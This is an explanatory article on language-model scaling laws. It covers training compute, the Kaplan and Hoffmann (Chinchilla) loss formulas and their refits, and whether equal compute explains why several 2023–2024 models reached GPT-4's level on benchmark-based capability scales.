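# Scaling laws and the prediction that equal compute yields equal capability

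## Training compute, loss and the similar models of 2023 and 2024

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate the error of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to the resources used to train it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that the error fell smoothly as they increased the size of the model, the amount of text or the amount of computation, over ranges of more than a millionfold. If the same formulas hold for every developer, two companies that use similar amounts of computation on similar text should produce similarly capable models. In 2023 and 2024, several companies did produce models near the level of OpenAI's GPT-4. Scaling laws are one possible explanation, and another is that the method had reached a level that nobody could easily pass.

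### How developers train a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) reports a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and an average of about 3.9 characters per token in English text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine the probabilities, over billions or trillions of tokens so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because it already contains the correct next token.

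The usual measure of error is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens. A model that guessed evenly among the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% on the correct token. No model can reach a loss of zero, because text is only partly predictable. Many words can follow "she opened the", for example. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) identifies the lowest possible loss with the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty that would remain even for an ideal predictor. The rest is the reducible loss, which more parameters or more data can remove.

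Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan and colleagues give a simple count. Running the model on one token uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes a second pass, backwards through the network, at about twice the cost. That makes six operations per parameter per token, leaving out some smaller terms:

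training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The Llama Team trained the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by six gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure that Meta reports. The same calculation for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, gives about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a hundredth as much.

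A developer can spend a given amount of compute on a large model and little text, or on a smaller model and more text. The model whose split gives the lowest loss is compute-optimal. From small-scale experiments, the Llama Team estimated that the compute-optimal model for its budget would have 402 billion parameters and train on 16.55 trillion tokens, very close to what it chose. The experiments also suggested that at large budgets a slightly wrong split raises the loss only a little.

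This first stage, pre-training, produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not dependably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers and on judgements of which of several answers is better. How much this adds to capability depends on the task. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI (2023) tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training and found equal results on average. It concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pre-training. The Llama Team, however, saw strong improvements in coding and reasoning during post-training. The sum above covers only pre-training.

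Outsiders rarely have comparable loss figures for rival models. OpenAI, for example, published GPT-4's loss on its own internal code, which no one else can use as a test. Comparisons therefore rely on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks whose answers a program can score. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, HumanEval has short Python programming tasks, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions.

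### The models near GPT-4's level

GPT-4 was well ahead of other developers' models when OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. It answered 86.4% of MMLU correctly, while the best language model from another developer had reached 70.7%. On HumanEval, the scores were 67.0% and 26.2%. GPT-4 led the capability index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, for roughly a year. The longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

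In early 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus matched GPT-4, and models from Google DeepMind, Meta, the French company Mistral AI, Alibaba and xAI did so later that year. When the Llama Team compared its largest model with a version of GPT-4, OpenAI's newer GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all four scored between 85% and 89% on one form of MMLU, and between 94% and 97% on a set of school mathematics problems. But how similar the models look depends a good deal on the test. Tests on which every model scores near the maximum cannot distinguish them, and on GPQA the same four ranged from 41% to 59%.

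*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale, much as chess players and puzzles can share a rating system. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The predicted score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted these values to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the fit can compare two models that have no benchmark in common. The scale sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense about what pronouns refer to, at 0 and its slope at 1. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 therefore implies a score of about 83% on WinoGrande, and Claude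 3.5 Sonnet's 1.81 implies about 86%. OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4. The fit uses neither training compute nor release date, so the scale can be used to test whether compute explains capability.

Epoch AI, where three of the five authors work, maintains a version of the scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on 41 benchmarks and uses different units. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The table gives the original scores for four models and Epoch AI's index scores for a wider group. The date for Claude 3 Opus comes from its version name and is a few days before its public release.

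| Model | Developer | Date | Score, Ho and colleagues | Index score (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 1.60 | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 1.67 | 126.5 (122.1–128.9) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April version | OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | – | 127.6 (123.0–128.8) |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 1.77 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, May version | Google DeepMind | 14 May 2024 | – | 127.2 (122.6–129.4) |
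| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 1.81 | 130 (fixed) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 23 July 2024 | – | 129.0 (124.7–130.8) |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral AI | 24 July 2024 | – | 127.5 (122.6–129.2) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | 19 September 2024 | – | 129.1 (122.9–130.7) |
| Grok-2, December version | xAI | 12 December 2024 | – | 130.8 (125.8–131.9) |

On the original scale, Claude 3 Opus is 0.07 units above GPT-4, GPT-4o 0.17 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.21. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. At that pace, 0.07 units is six or seven weeks of progress, and 0.21 units is between four and five months. When Ho and colleagues allowed the trend line to bend once, the bend fell in April 2024, with about 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. At the slower rate, 0.21 units is about seven months.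 That rate is low partly because the leading models of the period hardly improved on GPT-4, so it is not a fully independent measure of how small these gaps are.

Release dates give a somewhat different picture from these conversions, which describe differences in quality. Claude 3 Opus came out more than eleven months after GPT-4 and scored 0.07 higher, whereas the average pace of progress would have added about half a unit in that time. An explanation has to cover both why rivals needed about a year to reach GPT-4's level and why, for some months afterwards, neither they nor OpenAI got far beyond it. That period ended in the autumn of 2024, when an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.97 in October and OpenAI's o1 models, trained to reason at length before answering, scored even higher.

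The order of the models within the group is uncertain because their index intervals all overlap. The intervals are also wide enough that some true gaps could be larger than the central scores suggest. The March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 differ by 4.3 index points, nearly the whole distance between the lowest and highest scores in the table. Ho and colleagues also scored models separately on benchmarks whose results AI companies had publicised and on benchmarks they had not, and scores on the publicised benchmarks were 0.12 units higher on average. That difference was not statistically significant, but it is larger than the gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The group's scores are still clearly close together compared with those of other models of the time. Llama 2 70B, Meta's best model of July 2023, has an index score of 113.6.

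A single score also hides differences in what models are good at. Using one is partly justified because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Some of that agreement comes from mixing old models with new ones, which almost any test would rank in the same order, so it is probably weaker among models as similar as these. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and that several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a multimodal benchmark (one that goes beyond text). Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the companies were optimising for different things. They also cite Greg Burnham, who analysed nearly the same data and found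 a second number useful alongside general capability. He named it "Claudiness", meaning strength at coding combined with weakness at vision and mathematics.

The clearest of those cases involve models from 2025, but the Llama Team's comparison shows the same unevenness a year earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of the four models on GPQA and lowest on Nexus, a test of using software tools, where it got 46% to Llama's 59%. Because of this unevenness, two models with equal capability scores can still be quite different to work with.

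### Why equal compute might give equal capability

The scaling explanation for the cluster is that compute determines loss and loss determines capability. As developers add compute and divide it sensibly between parameters and tokens, loss falls along a predictable curve, and many design choices barely change it. Kaplan and colleagues found that a very wide 6-layer network came within 3% of the loss of a narrower 48-layer one, after adjusting for a small difference in parameter count. Lower loss should bring better results on tasks, because a model has to get a worked solution or a computer program right to predict its next token.

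Developers already rely on both links when they plan a large training run. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. From models with at most a thousandth of the compute, it also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a selection of HumanEval problems. The Llama Team combined the two links to forecast accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. It first related compute to the loss on correct answers, using models trained with up to 10²² FLOP. It then related that loss to the share of questions answered correctly, using older Llama models as well. The forecast for the 405-billion-parameter model, which used thousands of times as much compute as the small runs, was only slightly too low.

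In each of these cases a lab was forecasting its own next model. The argument about rival labs applies one lab's curve to another lab, which assumes that the two train on similar data and that their recipes (architecture, tuning, data selection and everything else in training apart from the amounts of compute and data) are about equally good. If two such labs each use 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the first link implies that their models reach the same loss, and the second implies that the models do equally well on tasks. On this account, the companies in the table built similar models because they used similar inputs, although OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4's size or compute, so the comparison must rely partly on outside estimates.

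## What the scaling formulas predict for two labs with equal compute

Researchers have fitted different formulas for how loss depends on compute, even though their experiments were similar. The two best known come from Kaplan and colleagues and from Hoffmann and colleagues.

### The Kaplan power laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They fitted a separate power law for each resource. In a power law, multiplying the input by some factor always multiplies the output by a corresponding factor, wherever on the curve one starts. When only the number of parameters N limited the model, the loss L followed

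L = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant, 8.8 × 10¹³ parameters. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The law for data has the same shape, with an exponent of 0.095. For training compute C, spent on a model of the best size, it is

L = (C_c / C)^0.050

with C_c equal to about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 3.4%.

These formulas allow the loss to fall below the entropy of text, which is impossible, so they must fail at some point. In Kaplan and colleagues' scheme, most extra compute goes into larger models and the amount of text grows slowly, so at some budget the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for that much text. They estimated that this contradiction appears at about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP and a loss of about 1.7, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used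 more than 40 times that much compute, so the compute law is a poor guide to models of its size.

### The Hoffmann formula

Hoffmann and colleagues gave the loss a floor and let parameters and training tokens (D) each contribute a separate term:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The floor E is the loss of an ideal predictor on the training text. The term A/N^α is the extra loss that a model with N parameters would have even after perfect training. The term B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample. These two terms make up the reducible loss. A and B set their size, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

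To find the lowest loss for a fixed budget, start from the count of six operations per parameter per token, C = 6ND. Once a lab has chosen N, the budget leaves it D = C/(6N) tokens, and the loss becomes

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the middle term and raises the last one. At the minimum the derivative with respect to N is zero, which simplifies to

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, a 1% increase in parameters would lower the loss by as much as the matching 1% cut in tokens would raise it. Solving for N and D gives

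N_best = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D_best = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The same condition makes the token term α/β times as large as the parameter term. Substituting N_best then leaves

L_best(C) = E + K/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α+β) and K = (1 + α/β) · A · 6^γ / G^α

The formula for the lowest reachable loss no longer contains N or D, only compute and five constants. The formal argument for equal loss at equal compute is therefore that two labs with the same constants and the same budget reach the same loss if both split the budget optimally between model size and data.

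### Losses at 10²⁵ FLOP

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the five constants to more than 400 training runs. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of those runs from the positions and colours of points in a published chart, refitted the formula, and found two errors in the original work. The original paper printed β as 0.28 where its source file had 0.2849, a difference that inflates the token term by about 13% for a typical run. The fitting program also stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them.

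The early stop also explains why the original confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, and why the original constants implied an optimal ratio of roughly 70 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods gave about 20, the ratio they used for their own model, Chinchilla. The refit also gives about 20.

| Constant | Original fit, unrounded | Refit (standard error) |
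|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

With these values the compute-optimal loss is approximately

original fit: L_best = 1.693 + 0.145 × (C/10²⁵)^−0.155

refit: L_best = 1.817 + 0.095 × (C/10²⁵)^−0.178

The next table gives the loss at three compute budgets, with the parameter and token counts that produce it. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close to the largest budget.

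| Training compute (FLOP) | Original fit: loss | Original fit: best split | Refit: loss | Refit: best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10²⁵ | 1.838 | 148 billion parameters, 11.2 trillion tokens | 1.912 | 312 billion parameters, 5.3 trillion tokens |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.823 | 204 billion parameters, 16.4 trillion tokens | 1.901 | 445 billion parameters, 7.5 trillion tokens |
| 4 × 10²⁵ | 1.810 | 279 billion parameters, 23.9 trillion tokens | 1.891 | 635 billion parameters, 10.5 trillion tokens |

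Doubling compute from 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP lowers the total loss by 0.8% in the original fit and 0.6% in the refit. The next doubling lowers it by another 0.7% and 0.5%, respectively. These changes are small mainly because the irreducible floor makes up 92% to 95% of the total loss at 10²⁵ FLOP. The reducible part falls faster, by 10% to 12% per doubling.

The absolute losses are much less reliable than the small differences between rows. The two fits differ by 0.07 to 0.08 at every budget, at least five times the effect of doubling the budget, even though they describe largely the same experiments. In the refit, the standard error of E alone is nearly three times that effect. The table also extends Hoffmann and colleagues' curve to more than 3,000 times the compute of their largest fixed-budget experiment, which used 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

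### How closely two labs have to match

On these figures, rival labs can reach similar losses with quite different compute budgets. Starting from 10²⁵ FLOP, a lab would need 2.4 times the compute to lower its total loss by 1% under the original fit, and 3.6 times under the refit. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss varied by about 0.02 between runs that differed only in their random starting point, which is more than the improvement from doubling compute under either fit. Their models were far smaller, so the comparison is rough.

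The split between parameters and tokens can also vary quite a lot with little effect on loss. Under the refit, a lab with 10²⁵ FLOP that trains a model of half the ideal size on twice the ideal number of tokens raises its loss by 0.003, about as much as if it had wasted 16% of its compute. Similarly, under Kaplan and colleagues' formulas, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

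A change of under 1% in total loss is not necessarily a small change in the model, though. From their parameters and tokens, the refit gives losses of 2.01 for GPT-3 and 1.89 for Llama 3.1 405B, a difference of about 6%. This is only an illustration, because neither company trained on Hoffmann and colleagues' text. Llama 3.1 405B used about 120 times as much compute and answers roughly twice as many MMLU questions correctly. Doubling compute at 10²⁵ FLOP lowers the loss by about a tenth of the difference between the two models. That is a better reason than the raw percentage to think that a twofold difference in compute would be hard to see in benchmark results, and it suggests that a tenfold difference would be visible.

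The same flatness makes the similarity of the 2023 and 2024 models weak evidence for these particular formulas. An observation supports a theory to the extent that rival theories predict something else. Almost any curve that rises slowly with compute, whether the Hoffmann formula or a straight line against the logarithm of compute, predicts similar capability for labs whose budgets differ by a factor of about two.

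Controlled training runs have not established a single formula either. In Kaplan and colleagues' joint formula for parameters and data, a shortage of one affects the benefit of the other, whereas the Hoffmann formula adds the two terms. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of both. In one large collection of runs, the combined formula had about a third of the Hoffmann formula's error when extrapolating to larger models, though it was hardly better on the runs farthest from the fitted range.

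Even with the formula fixed, the constants remain uncertain. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of runs, including Llama 3's, and searched for constants that fitted at least as well as those from the standard method. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set. Across the four sets, the least optimistic curve required 14 to 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic one to reach the same loss. Part of that gap arose because the standard method had missed the best fit. But in a synthetic example, two sets of constants within 1% of the best fit still gave curves that differed by a factor of 75.

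If two labs have exactly equal compute and share a curve, they get the same loss wherever the curve lies, so this uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison. It does affect how much two labs' budgets can differ before the difference shows, so the factors of 2.4 and 3.6 above are not firm limits.

### Three versions of the claim

"Equal compute gives equal capability" can mean at least three things. It can mean that compute alone determines capability, regardless of a lab's data or training recipe. It can mean that compute determines capability for labs that use the same data and recipe. Or it can mean that compute determines capability on average, with individual labs above or below the average by a measurable amount.

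Equal compute alone does not guarantee equal capability. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, point out that a trillion tokens would be useless if every one were the word "the". Realistic choices also matter. Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla beat DeepMind's earlier model Gopher on most tasks with the same compute, largely because it split that compute better between parameters and tokens.

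The formulas support the equal-compute prediction only for labs with the same data and recipe, because their constants were fitted to one set of experiments. In the Hoffmann formula, E depends on the training text, A and α on how well the architecture can approximate an ideal predictor, and B and β on both the training procedure and the text. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that both fitted exponents were below one half, the value that theory gives for simpler cases, and urged developers to raise them. That advice would make little sense if the exponents were the same for every recipe. Kaplan and colleagues also warn that the scale constants in their formulas depend on the vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning.

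The loss a scaling formula predicts for a given amount of compute depends heavily on the text. In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) used one recipe to train 88 models on each of six data sets and fitted the Hoffmann formula to each set separately. The floor E was 2.15 for FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and 0.86 for StarCoder, a collection of computer code. At 10²¹ FLOP, the fitted constants give a lowest loss of about 2.42 on the web pages and 0.98 on the code. The loss is lower on code because each token is easier to predict, not because the models are better.

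Two labs' losses on their own training text are therefore not comparable, and a fair comparison needs a common test. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks a sensible continuation of a short passage. For each data set, they estimated the loss on the correct answers that a model would reach with unlimited parameters and tokens. The estimates for the four data sets made up largely of general web text or educational material lay between 2.08 and 2.12, although their loss floors on their own text ranged from 1.55 to 2.15. The estimate was 2.39 for the mathematical collection and 2.48 for code. So labs with broadly similar data may reach similar losses on this test, but labs with very different data would still differ however much compute they added.

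Some quantities carry over from one data set to another. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their analysis on a second web collection and on code, and again found that parameters and tokens should grow at roughly equal rates. They concluded that their results did not depend on the data set, but they had tested only how to divide a compute budget, and two labs can divide it the same way and still reach different losses. Theory also gives a reason to expect labs with similar text to share an exponent. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the data exponent from two measurable properties of a text: how quickly extra context reduces uncertainty about the next token, and how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance. For TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the predicted exponent is about 0.18, which agrees with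 the loss curves of trained models. If this holds for the much more varied text that large labs use, architecture should have little effect on that exponent.

"The same recipe" also has to include equally good tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters after trying different numbers of training settings, such as learning rates, at each size. They could see no scaling law with four settings per size, and got an accurate one only with 256. The curve describes the loss that well-tuned models achieve, so a lab that tunes badly will get a higher loss than it predicts. Bad tuning may be a smaller problem for large models, since the share of settings that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

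The statistical claim needs information that neither formula contains. If each lab i has its own curve, E_i + K_i/C^γ_i, then the average over labs and the spread around it depend on how much the constants differ from lab to lab, and experiments within one lab cannot reveal that. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, write the differences into the formula directly. They derive a capability score S from benchmark results, and for each family of models f, such as the Llama 2 models, they fit

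S = θ_f · log C + ν_f

The slope θ_f is how much a family gains from extra compute, and the intercept ν_f reflects how well it does at a given level of compute. Within the families examined, the line explained over 90% of the variation in the main score, but the line differed from family to family.

When two families have the same slope θ, the gap between them can be expressed as a difference in compute. If one family's intercept is higher by θ · log k, it does as well as the other would with k times the compute. Effective compute applies this idea by multiplying a lab's training compute by a factor for the efficiency of its recipe. The conversion also makes it less important that labs share a recipe. If better methods act only as a multiplier on compute, a lab that is twice as efficient as a rival gains only as much as it would from doubling its compute, which in the refit lowers loss by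 about 0.01 at 10²⁵ FLOP. Changes that alter the exponents or the floor on a common test can't be expressed as a fixed multiplier.

The size of the differences between labs has to be measured, but it is not zero. When Liu and colleagues predicted the benchmark scores of 92 open models, adding details of architecture and data to model size and token count improved the predictions by 3% to 28%, depending on the benchmark.

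### The missing relation between loss and capability

Neither loss formula has a term for capability. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have little to do with whether a model can prove a theorem or repair a program. A fall of 0.01 could come from slightly better guesses at many common words, or from much better guesses at the few tokens where reasoning succeeds or fails. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide qualitative changes in what models can do.

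Predicting capability from compute also requires a mapping from loss to capability, say S = f(L). Doubling compute then changes S by roughly the fall in loss multiplied by the steepness of f at that point. If f is nearly flat there, labs with quite different compute budgets will score alike. If it is steep, a small difference in loss could separate a model that usually fails a task from one that usually succeeds. The constants E, A, B, α and β do not determine how steep f is.

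Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried one such mapping. They predicted the share of multiple-choice questions a model gets wrong from the reducible part of its training loss:

error = M + K(L − E)^κ

M, K and κ are constants fitted to each task, and this K is separate from the one in the compute formula. The formula fit the average over several tasks fairly well but was systematically wrong for some individual tasks. In the formula, error grows without limit as the loss rises, but even random answers are sometimes correct. Adding a fourth constant for the level of chance helped on MMLU and HellaSwag but seemed to introduce errors on other tasks. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier result that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably with scale.

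The mapping can also differ between labs. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) compared models with the same architecture and vocabulary and found that pre-training data substantially changed the relation between their losses on different texts. Two labs' models with the same loss on one text could therefore have different losses on the material that a benchmark tests. Post-training, which the loss formulas do not cover, adds a further difference.

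## Training experiments on whether equal compute gives equal loss

To test directly whether compute determines loss, researchers hold compute fixed, change one thing about training and measure the effect on loss. They usually express the effect as a compute saving. If an old method needs three times as much compute as a new one to reach the same loss, the new method saves a factor of three. Researchers can then use the same unit to compare a change of optimiser, a change of training text and a difference in the amount of compute two labs use.

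### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind ran an experiment of this kind at the scale of the largest models of the time. Its model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, the usual amount for large models then. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted from smaller runs that the same budget, about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, would give a better result with a model a quarter of the size and more than four times the text, and they trained Chinchilla to test this. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, so the two compute budgets were close but not equal.

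| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| WikiText-103 perplexity (lower is better) | 7.75 | 7.16 |

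Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the last row corresponds to a difference of about 0.08 in loss. Hoffmann and colleagues gave this result less weight than those on MMLU and BIG-bench, because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which was more likely to have included some of the test passages.

The Hoffmann formula can express the gap in compute. With its original constants, a model that split its compute well between parameters and training data would have reached Gopher's predicted loss with about a third of Gopher's compute. With the refitted constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, it would have needed about half. The gap was easy to see on MMLU and in reading comprehension but did not show on PIQA, so similar scores on a single benchmark are weak evidence of equal training.

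Some of the gap probably has other causes. Chinchilla used a newer version of the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), which lowers the loss, and a slightly different tokeniser and mixture of text. DeepMind had only this one pair of large runs to compare, and none at sizes in between.

### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann recommended different splits

Gopher's split of compute between model size and training text was reasonable by the standards of 2020. For each tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. The best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73 in the first recommendation and as roughly C^0.50 in the second. Such a large disagreement between two careful teams suggested that each lab might have its own scaling law.

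Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter adjustment, was the cause. Developers normally raise it gradually at the start of training (the warmup) and lower it towards the end (the decay). Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every run, even short ones.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this with over 900 training runs on models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They first copied the main features of Kaplan and colleagues' set-up and got an exponent of 0.84 on a collection of web pages, near the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before correcting for batch size. Then they removed the suspected causes one at a time:

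- Kaplan and colleagues had left the network's last layer, which turns its output into token probabilities, out of the compute count. This missed about 10% of the compute in the largest models and about 90% in the smallest. Counting it brought the exponent down to 0.71.
- The warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens, longer than some small models should have trained in total. Shortening it gave 0.60.
- Matching the decay to the length of each run gave 0.57, so Hoffmann and colleagues' own explanation accounted for little of the gap.
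- Choosing the learning rate, the batch size (how much text the model processes between adjustments) and one optimiser setting separately for each model size gave 0.50, even with no decay at all.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. Kaplan and colleagues had also excluded the embedding parameters from their counts. These parameters turn each token into a list of numbers and make up a large share of a small model. Pearce and Song removed them from the count in the Hoffmann formula and simulated models in Kaplan and colleagues' size range. The simulated exponent was 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones, whereas the formula itself implies 0.46 and 0.51. They then trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded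 the embeddings.

Both accounts trace the conflict to ways of counting and training that distort results for small models most. But Pearce and Song did not examine the warmup, and they set out to explain Kaplan and colleagues' corrected figure of 0.73, not the 0.88. Porian and colleagues also got nearly the same final exponent, 0.52, on a second data set they had not tuned for. This is fairly good evidence that different teams can find the same rule for splitting compute, but it doesn't show whether they reach the same loss.

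Developers who made this mistake wasted compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) calculated that at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a model whose compute is split by Kaplan and colleagues' rule needs 3.7 times as much compute as one that uses Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, and that the penalty grows at larger budgets. The calculation assumes the Hoffmann formula is correct, and few developers have said which rule they used. The corrected advice was public from March 2022, so bad splits probably explain little of the difference between models trained for 2023 and 2024.

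### Tuning

Two labs with the same compute budget, the same data and the same split between model size and training tokens can still get different losses if one of them picks worse hyperparameters. When Lourie and colleagues tried 16 hyperparameter settings per model size, the bad runs added too much noise to fit a scaling law. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. How they counted parameters made little difference compared with how many settings they tried.

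Lourie and colleagues found that their larger models were easier to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, so a lab that tried ten random settings would have a 56% chance of finding at least one that good. At 134 million parameters, 28.1% of settings came that close, which raises the chance to 96%. If this trend continues, labs training large models should end up with more similar losses than labs training small ones, because each is less likely to be held back by a poor choice of settings. Lourie and colleagues also estimated how many independent directions in the space of settings really affect the loss, and found that the number fell towards one as models grew.

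Porian and colleagues saw a similar pattern. At their smallest budgets, a shorter warmup and better tuning each lowered the loss by up to 0.5, a very large improvement by the standards of large models. At their largest budgets, neither made much difference. Learning-rate decay, however, helped more as compute grew, so a lab can't assume that every setting matters less at larger scale.

This result is limited evidence about frontier models for two reasons. First, Lourie and colleagues' largest model had 268 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B is about 1,500 times as large. Second, their margin for "near the best", 0.1 bits per character, is wide. At about four characters per token, it equals roughly 0.27 nats per token, whereas doubling compute at 10²⁵ FLOP lowers the loss by only about 0.01. Two labs' models could both be well within this margin and still differ in loss by far more than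 a doubling of compute would produce.

### Architecture and algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues measured how much compute several well-known improvements save by putting older components back into a small modern transformer (3.6 million parameters), the type of network that all the models in the GPT-4 group use. A newer activation function, a simple operation inside each layer, saved a factor of 1.17. A newer way of encoding token positions saved a factor of 1.44, and moving the normalisation step, which keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range, saved 1.87. The AdamW optimiser saved 1.67 over a plainer method. The common learning-rate schedules were within 5% of each other.

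Together, these changes save less compute than the product of their individual savings. Four of them should have saved a factor of 3.55, but Gundlach and colleagues measured a factor of 1.33 when they compared fitted scaling curves and 2.7 when they compared single training runs. Their explanation is that components suit one another, so an old component does more harm in a modern model than in the model it came from. A long list of differences between two labs' recipes may therefore add up to less than it seems to.

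Large models did differ in whether they used mixture of experts, an architecture in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the model can be larger for the same compute. Gundlach and colleagues did not test it because it is hard to reproduce in small models. From earlier studies, they estimated that it saves compute by up to about a factor of two, though some comparisons at equal compute showed a clearly smaller saving.

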